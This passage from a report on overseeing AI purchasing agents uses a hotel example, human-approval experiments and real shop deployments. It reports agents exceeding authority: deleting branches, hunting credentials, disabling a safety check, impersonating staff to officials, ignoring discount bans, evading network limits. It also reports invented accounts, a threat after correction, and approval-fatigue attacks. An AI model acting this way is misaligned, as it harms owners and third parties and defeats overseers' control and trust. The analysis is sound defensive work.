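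The records should show what the agent did. Passi and Singh warn against asking an agent to explain its actions afterwards, because the explanation can be coherent but wrong. If the bookkeeper wants to know why the agent chose polyester sheets, she needs the product pages it read and the list of codes it drafted.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest adapting the controls that companies already use for employees. They distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorised to do. A receptionist, for example, may have a key to the wine cellar but no permission to take the wine. The lawyers recommend realistic tests of whether an agent obeys its restrictions, waits for approval and resists manipulation. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company can restrict, reconfigure, suspend or retire it.

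GRC Report, a trade publication, argues that companies shouldn't treat an agent as an employee, because putting it on the organisation chart makes it less clear who is responsible. It says they should manage the agent as software from an outside supplier, with checks on the supplier, contractual protections and continued monitoring. This describes the hotel's relationship with the builder better than the employee comparison does. But the bookkeeper can't tell from a contract which purchases the agent may make, so the distinction between access and authority is still useful.

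### Cost and speed

Companies buy agents to save time, and these remedies use up some of that time. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that companies have to use agents because the productivity gains are too large to forgo and competitors will take them. Its author discloses that his company, Redpanda, builds infrastructure for agents. He also considers it dangerous to deploy agents without governance, so he isn't arguing against controlling them.

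Two hours of review a week at €30 an hour would cost the hotel €60, or about €3,100 a year. That is a reasonable expense if the agent saves twelve hours of staff time a week, worth €360. If it saves only three hours, worth €90, the hotel keeps €30 a week before paying for the software. The owner could make the agent look more profitable by expecting the bookkeeper to fit the reviews around her other work, but the bookkeeper would then have less time to do either job properly.

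Passi and Singh reply that organisations should choose where to slow an agent down. Holding ordinary payments until Friday wouldn't delay the hotel's orders, but the hotel would lose any discounts for early payment, and it would need a faster check for a supplier that demands money in advance.

This reply works less well for rotation and practice without AI, which take staff time every month and whose benefit is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues don't compare the cost of their remedies with the losses they would prevent. A hotel that pays for them may have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and the rival may go years without a serious mistake.

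Small deployers also have little bargaining power. A hotel chain might persuade a builder to accept an independent audit, but a forty-room hotel will probably have to accept the standard contract. It can still compare builders' terms and avoid any builder that won't let customers export their agent's logs.

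## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

The hotel calculations so far are based on a guess that the manager stops half of the harmful actions she reviews. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment in which people stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions. The company used this result to argue for making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so the result deserves some suspicion. A few independent experiments, several of them about shopping, bookings and payments, help show how widely it applies.

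### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

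The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 14%. Auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
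|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the reviewer and these people, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. That would have raised the catch rate only from the reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would probably have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

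If a company had let these testers overrule its reviewer, and they had decided as they did in the study, the 800 commands that the reviewer blocked and they approved would all have gone ahead. The combined catch rate would have been 13%. This is a worst case, because a warning from the reviewer would probably have made the testers more careful, but it is still a good reason to have some prohibitions that nobody can lift with a click.

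Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said it chose the command's position at random. The drop may instead reflect who gets that far, since people who click through requests without reading may reach the fiftieth more often.

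### What could have made the testers careless

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low figure. The bigger problems are that Anthropic commissioned the test of its own product and that the people and commands in it may not resemble those in an ordinary business.

The testers had no stake in the code, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a folder. Refusing a command may have seemed like delaying a job they wanted to finish. The hotel's manager would have to explain a fraudulent payment to the owner, so she would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful.

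Even a manager three times as vigilant as the testers would catch only 41% of dangerous actions, less than half of auto mode's 89%. She might still be worth asking about large payments, but that catch rate would be a poor reason to prefer her to the reviewer for everything.

The experiment also made the danger easier to spot. Each session contained one planted command that was clearly dangerous in itself, so a careful reader didn't need to know anything else. The experiment didn't test cases where the action looks ordinary but the manager knows why it is wrong, which is when she is most useful. For example, she may know that a wedding party has just cancelled by telephone when the agent asks to order its breakfast.

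Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands each side stopped in this experiment. A tester who refused everything would have caught every planted command but also blocked all the harmless ones. Auto mode's low rate of mistaken blocks comes from a separate test of an earlier version in March.

### Harm in real sessions

To study real use outside the experiment, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

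About 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. These users were working on their own projects, which partly answers the objection that the testers had nothing to lose.

But both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

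Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live payment system may follow Anthropic's advice and pick manual approval because the work is risky. The riskier work would then lead to more harm in manual sessions, however well users judged what to approve.

Auto mode's reviewer sometimes treats an action as approved when the user never consented to it. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would count some of the harm that auto mode let through as harm the user had requested, making auto mode look safer than it was.

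### What users approve, reject and switch off

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many of them approve without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands. But users often reject a plan because they want to change it. The hotel's manager might reject a plan to buy white towels because she wants grey ones, or because reading it reminded her that the hotel also needs bath mats. She could reject four plans in ten for such reasons and still approve one that pays a deposit to a fraudster.

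Many users reduce the number of approval requests they get. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to let almost any command run. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A manager tired of approving soap orders might similarly tell the agent to stop asking about suppliers it had used before, including the supplier whose bank details a fraudster had just changed.

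Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows a user's message), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

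Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. It also argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but the common reasons don't include spotting a dangerous action. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and a count of how often people press it isn't proof either.

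The trend has other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning how to change the setting. People can also test and compare software before release, which Anthropic notes makes it unusually easy to supervise, but the hotel can't test a payment before sending it.

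### Supervising agents that shop, book and pay

The experiment closest to the hotel's case is *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people used an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a repair. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. Some people could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

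The assistant's plans for the three riskiest tasks each contained a flaw. Participants who couldn't edit a plan still had to say whether they trusted it to produce the right result. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of them trusted the flawed plans.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and separately sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Participants who could approve or correct each step but couldn't edit the plan never got this task right. Of those who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% succeeded.

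Across all six tasks, the assistant reached the right result 54% of the time without human involvement, 53% when people reviewed each step, and 56% when they could also edit the plan. These differences are too small to show a benefit. Reviewing each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23% for a trip to Japan, where the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. But when the assistant had a correct plan for setting an alarm, letting people edit that plan lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

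The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. People's willingness to trust a plausible plan has probably changed less. The participants were also paid crowd workers whose bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only five pence, so they had little more at stake than Anthropic's testers.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence for supervision. The researchers tested 16 dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices such as sharing their data. Each of 22 participants did half of the tasks alone and, for the other half, supervised a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Participants could let the recording continue or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

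Supervisors avoided ten of the dark patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, they avoided harmful default settings in 80% of cases, compared with 33% for people working alone. They also nearly always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to, such as before it placed an order. Anthropic's testers behaved very differently, perhaps because they faced many more requests.

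Often, though, the supervisors succeeded by stopping the whole task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping had no consequences for them in the experiment, but a hotel manager who did the same might have no bread to serve at breakfast. Supervisors were also slightly less likely to notice the manipulation, because they concentrated on the product or page the agent had chosen. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only later that they might be too small.

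A pause by the agent wasn't always enough either. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it stopped to ask before accepting terms of service and creating an account. But supervisors avoided unfavourable terms hidden in the text in only 33% of cases, and an unnecessary registration in 25%. Each figure comes from about a dozen people. The experiment compared supervisors with people working alone, so it can't show how much supervisors improved on the agent.

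### Errors that look like success

An agent's error is harder to catch when everything around it looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use a web agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

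In a later test with 12 people, those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The hotel's manager could make the same mistake with the polyester sheets, because a summary of the agent's steps would look fine.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used both the old and new displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. The results imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display helped them find those errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

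Thirteen out of 24 is 54%, far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. One plausible reason for the gap is that these participants had about five minutes for each answer and had to say whether it was correct, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad request while working on something else. If this explains the difference, the hotel should make approval a separate task with time set aside for it.

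Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes more reliably when there is a visible sign of failure. The 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed its checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained confident, either because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem or because they misread evidence of it.

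This result is worrying for developers who rely on automated tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Relying on tests saves them from reading code that is difficult to review, but it doesn't catch the kind of defect that participants missed in the experiment.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled discovering that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". A business can deliberately create such moments by having ordinary software look for discrepancies. For the kitchen invoice, it could compare the bank account number with the one used for the last payment and show the manager both when they differ.

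### When more requests let more danger through

A company can ask for too many approvals if each request makes the next one less likely to get proper attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored this by simulating a reviewer of 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the 50th and its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

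When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions that seemed riskiest, that share fell to 42%. Some dangerous actions passed without review, but the reviewer had more attention left for the others. A simulated reviewer who could handle 50 requests before tiring did best when sent 72% of the actions.

Turan stresses that this result follows from an assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of real people. Turan assumes reviewers start out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early on, and fatigue made them worse. Finding the best number of requests for the hotel would require measuring how well a manager reviews purchases.

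An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that cause approval fatigue or hide a dangerous action behind a harmless summary. In Turan's simulation, when a system sent most routine actions for approval, a malicious action had a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent only about a quarter for approval still blocked the attack after 50 harmless actions and began to fail after about 100.

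The hotel may be able to keep the number of approval requests low. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, appeared irreversible. At the same rate, 12 of the purchasing agent's 1,500 daily actions would need approval because they were irreversible. The true number could be higher, because the hotel's agent pays invoices and nearly half of Anthropic's sample came from software work.

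### What asking about the €20,000 invoice is worth

Under the earlier rule for when to ask, if the manager catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, asking her about the kitchen invoice saves €13.60 on average (0.136 × 0.005 × €20,000). That is less than the €50 saved with a 50% catch rate, but more than the €5 it costs to ask. If the request arrives after 50 others and her catch rate has fallen to 5%, asking saves €5 on average, which equals the cost.

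Asking the manager to approve fifty €40 soap orders would cost €25 of her time and prevent about €2.70 of losses. If the requests also lowered her catch rate from 17% to 5%, asking her about the kitchen invoice later that day would be worth €12 less.

Asking the manager helps even less after an automated reviewer has approved the payment. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, asking her would save less than €1, compared with €8.50 in the earlier example of a reviewer that missed 17% of frauds.

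However, the €5 pays for a phone call to the supplier, while the testers only had to read a request. If such calls expose nine frauds in ten, asking saves €90 without an automated reviewer and about €15 with one. To make sure the manager calls, the owner can hold any payment to a new account until she enters the name of the person she spoke to.

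## Whether a mandate can say enough, and whether agents keep to it

Because people miss many of the dangerous actions they review, the hotel relies heavily on its agent to keep to the mandate. This can go wrong in three ways. An omission is a gap in what the owner wrote. For example, she never mentioned that the hotel closes for repairs in February, so the agent orders breakfast for guests who aren't coming. A misreading happens when she covered the point but the agent took her words differently. She asks for "the usual towels", meaning the white ones, and it orders the grey ones it bought last week. Overstepping happens when the agent understands a limit and crosses it anyway. It might split a €900 invoice into two payments of €450 to get around the owner's €500 limit.

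The owner needs to know which of these happened, because a better-written mandate won't help if the agent disregards it. She often can't tell from the result, since a payment to the wrong firm looks the same on the bank statement whichever failure caused it.

Anthropic sorts its coding agent's dangerous actions by cause. The agent may misjudge what an action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it didn't see this last cause in practice. The agent may also be "overeager", meaning that it understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. Overeagerness includes both overstepping, where the agent knows that it lacks permission, and misreading its mandate, where it wrongly assumes that it has permission.

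### Why a goal doesn't authorise every means

Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents and has published adapted examples. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and developers keep some on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

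In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on shared machines. The agent searched the list of jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

A colleague might have understood both requests, or would have asked "Which one?" The agent guessed and acted in a way that was hard to reverse. If it had shown the user the three jobs with similar names and waited, correcting a wrong guess would have taken a few seconds. The hotel's manager could cause the same problem by saying "cancel the towel order" when there are two, one of them for the spa that rents the ground floor.

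In other logged cases, the goal was clear, but the agent chose a means that nobody had offered it. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Another tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with the check switched off. Both actions would have helped to finish the job. Anthropic therefore tells auto mode's reviewer to check whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action is related to the user's goal.

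The stricter test makes sense because the means can cost more than the goal is worth, or may belong to someone else. An owner who says "make sure we have bread by seven" doesn't want to pay €300 for a taxi to bring it from the next city. And if the agent finds the neighbouring restaurant's supplier password in an old email, the owner can't authorise the agent to order on that account, however badly the hotel needs bread.

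An owner can't name every permitted step. A reasonable compromise is to let a goal cover ordinary, reversible steps that use what the owner has handed over, and to require separate permission for anything else. The agent must still judge which steps are ordinary. Using a second model doesn't fully solve this problem. Auto mode had a 17% miss rate, and most of the misses examined came from inferring more consent than the user's words gave.

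### A vending machine with orders to make a profit

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for weeks, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the agent's mandate. It began by calling the agent the owner of a vending machine and continued, "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Its instructions also gave the machine's capacity and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." This loosely limited order size, but the quoted part set no minimum price.

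The agent chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Its email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world. Andon Labs employees answered its messages to wholesalers without telling the agent, and they also restocked the fridge.

The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the steepest fall came when the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The agent also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

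Few of these losses came from an omission in the mandate, which plainly asked for profit. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. It treated customers' wishes almost as instructions from its principal. If the hotel's agent made the same mistake, suppliers would benefit whenever they asked for a price rise.

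Some of the agent's problems were unrelated to the wording of its mandate. It once invented a conversation about restocking with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to look for another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. It later claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs repeated the experiment at other companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. In the worst example, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet priced everything at $1 for a "happy hour". It agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and offered another a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled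 orders.

In the same report, agents gave discounts after Andon Labs had explicitly told them not to. They may have been overstepping, but Andon Labs warns that it is hard to tell forgetting or making things up from deliberate deception. An agent that runs for months can't keep its whole history in context, so it may have lost the instruction. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, which suggests that at least some of the failures were lapses.

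### What helped in the second phase

By December 2025 the office shop had improved. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase using Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks in which the business sold at a loss became rare.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. The agent now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before placing an order. Prices and waiting times increased, but both became more realistic.

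Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved more than 800 requests to be lenient with customers, about eight times as many as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. In one pep talk, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

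These results don't show which change helped most, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Its employees had also grown tired of pestering the agent for discounts. And the figures improved while a person still had to approve every purchase, because the agent was deliberately given no way to pay.

The remaining failures often involved things the mandate had left out. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Someone writing a mandate for a snack shop would be unlikely to mention that law. After a report of shoplifting, one of the agents tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone.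 Again, it backed down when a person objected.

Less friendly customers did more damage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run their own test, they talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

All these results are old by AI standards. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave newer models much more power and tried them in businesses open to the public.

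The first was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna used a company card to hire decorators and buy stock. It also interviewed applicants and recruited two shop workers. People at Andon Labs kept some tasks for themselves, including signing the lease and obtaining the permits. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employed the workers, with guaranteed pay.

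A mandate this short leaves out a great deal. This one limited spending but didn't mention borrowing, and Luna applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna also didn't always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI. When one applicant said he couldn't see Luna's face, it replied that it didn't have one.

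Other failures were ordinary mismanagement. Luna forgot to schedule staff for opening day, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on the *New York Times*, adds that Luna kept ordering candles. Luna also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale.

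The shop had lost about $13,000 within weeks of opening, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent of $7,500 a month would take half of that. In September, Slashdot summarized a visit by the news site SFGATE and reported that the shop was still losing money. Andon Labs had never expected much profit, so the losses are weaker evidence of the agent's ability than they would be for a shop on a cheaper street.

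Luna also lost track of a policy that it had written itself. A rule in an agent's notes has no effect if the agent doesn't look it up, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed a reminder of the policy before it dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

The second business was a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. According to a summary by Financial Radars, Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona hired the baristas and ordered the supplies, while people made the coffee and an Andon Labs employee occasionally dealt with the till and the technology.

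AP (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so these figures don't measure the café's weekly loss.

Mona's purchases showed how much a manager normally knows without being told. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

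Andon Labs also had some limits that it did not write into the mandate. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Mona offered good salaries, but Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AFP that the company would have stepped in otherwise. Nobody seems to have stepped in as readily over working hours. A barista said that Mona messaged him throughout the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

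In the most serious failure, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the officials who issue alcohol licences, because it reasoned that they would answer a human name faster. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, someone told it to stop, and it then did the same thing under a different colleague's name.

The first email can be attributed to an omission in the instructions, if nobody had thought to forbid impersonation. The second is harder to classify. Mona may have forgotten the correction, read it as a ban on using only that one colleague's name, or understood it and ignored it. The reason made no difference to the officials, but a clearer instruction would help only if Mona had read the ban too narrowly.

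Newer models have produced mixed results. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a more recent buying agent refused to obtain illegal goods and rejected a forged letter of authorisation, which might well have fooled the 2025 vending agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, says that Claude Fable 5 did poorly in an Andon Labs vending test and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. This is a second-hand summary, but if accurate, it would resemble the onion contract, in which an agent told to make money overlooked a law that nobody had mentioned.

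### When a more capable agent is worse at keeping to its limits

Shopkeeping improved along with the models and tools from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. However, a decision by OpenAI in September 2026 is evidence against expecting the remaining failures to disappear as models improve.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

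The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that stops at every obstacle is tiresome, but if it never stops, it will eventually go around one that somebody put there on purpose. At the hotel, a payment might be refused because of a fault in the bank's website or because it exceeds the owner's spending limit.

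These accounts draw on an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. They give no failure rates and don't establish how often the model knew it lacked permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate why the model was worse in this respect than its predecessor.

The evidence of overstepping is clearer for that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model may have suspected that the tests were simulations, so it could behave differently in a real business. Still, a more precise mandate wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified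 the limit.

### Which remedy answers which failure

People who favour giving agents more freedom have four main replies to this record. Each works better against some failures than others.

| Remedy | Omission | Misreading | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower mandate | Leaves the owner fewer situations to foresee | Helps if it names the exact order, supplier or account | Doesn't help |
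| Short expiry | Stops the agent from acting for long on outdated terms | Limits repeated mistakes, but not a single one | Limits how long it can continue |
| Technical limits on permissions | Cap the damage, where a limit covers that kind of action | Cap the damage in the same way | The main defence |
| Asking when consent is unclear | Helps if the agent notices the gap | The most direct remedy | Doesn't help, because the agent already knows the answer |

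The shop experiments support narrower mandates up to a point. The mandate to "turn a profit" left Luna to decide whether to borrow and what to tell applicants. The hotel's agent can't make many decisions of this kind, because its mandate covers twelve suppliers and four kinds of product. But a narrow mandate can itself be wrong, as with the polyester sheets, and it only works if the agent follows it. Andon Labs' agent did not keep to a ban on discounts, which was about as narrow as an instruction can be.

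A required procedure seems to work better than a prohibition alone. An agent told not to sell at a loss has to remember the rule at the right moment, whereas the second-phase shopkeeper had to look up the cost before it quoted a price. The hotel could require its agent to retrieve the last price paid before it accepts a new one. If ordinary software refuses any order that doesn't include the last price paid, the rule no longer depends on the agent's memory.

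A short expiry period helps most when circumstances change. If a mandate lapses every Friday, the owner has a regular chance to add new information, such as that the hotel is closing for repairs. Short expiry also reduces the total at risk when there is a spending limit. With the hotel's cap of €4,000 a week, an agent that went wrong immediately after a renewal could misspend at most €4,000 under a weekly mandate, and about €17,000 under a monthly one. Expiry does not protect against a single fast mistake, such as deleting the wrong branch.

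That spending cap works against all three failures, because the bank can enforce it without knowing why the agent is trying to overspend. Other technical limits in the experiments had the same advantage. The office shopkeeper couldn't pay for anything itself. When one of Andon Labs' vending agents drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms, a person reviewed the message and it never went out. Apparently no one reviewed Mona's emails to the licensing officials before they were sent.

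Technical limits need testing too. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The agent was based on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

Asking when consent is unclear would have prevented both the deleted branches and the cancelled job, if the agent had noticed it was guessing. Agents may not reliably notice. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna writes that it asks "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties, but it doesn't mention doubt about whether it has permission. The post is weak evidence of what Luna does, because an agent's account of its own work can be false. Another Andon Labs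 agent invented a pricing team when someone from the company asked who made sure its prices were fair.

Instructions from outside can also weaken a rule that an agent must ask first. Agent skills, for example, are reusable instruction files that people share online. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million English-language skills and estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, usually without any condition.

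The owner should therefore have software enforce the rule where she can, as with payments to new accounts. Where she can't, the form of the agent's question matters, because people often click yes to a question like "May I cancel the order?" without reading. If the agent instead asks "Which of these two orders should I cancel, yours or the spa's?", there is no yes button, so the manager has to look at both orders before answering.

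## Who answers in law when an agent exceeds its mandate

The hotel's agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing and lose somebody money, however carefully the owner writes the mandate. Whoever expects to bear that loss has a reason to pay for checks beforehand. In the earlier rule for when to ask, *L* was the whole loss from a harmful action, but a company deciding whether to add a check will probably count only its own share of that loss.

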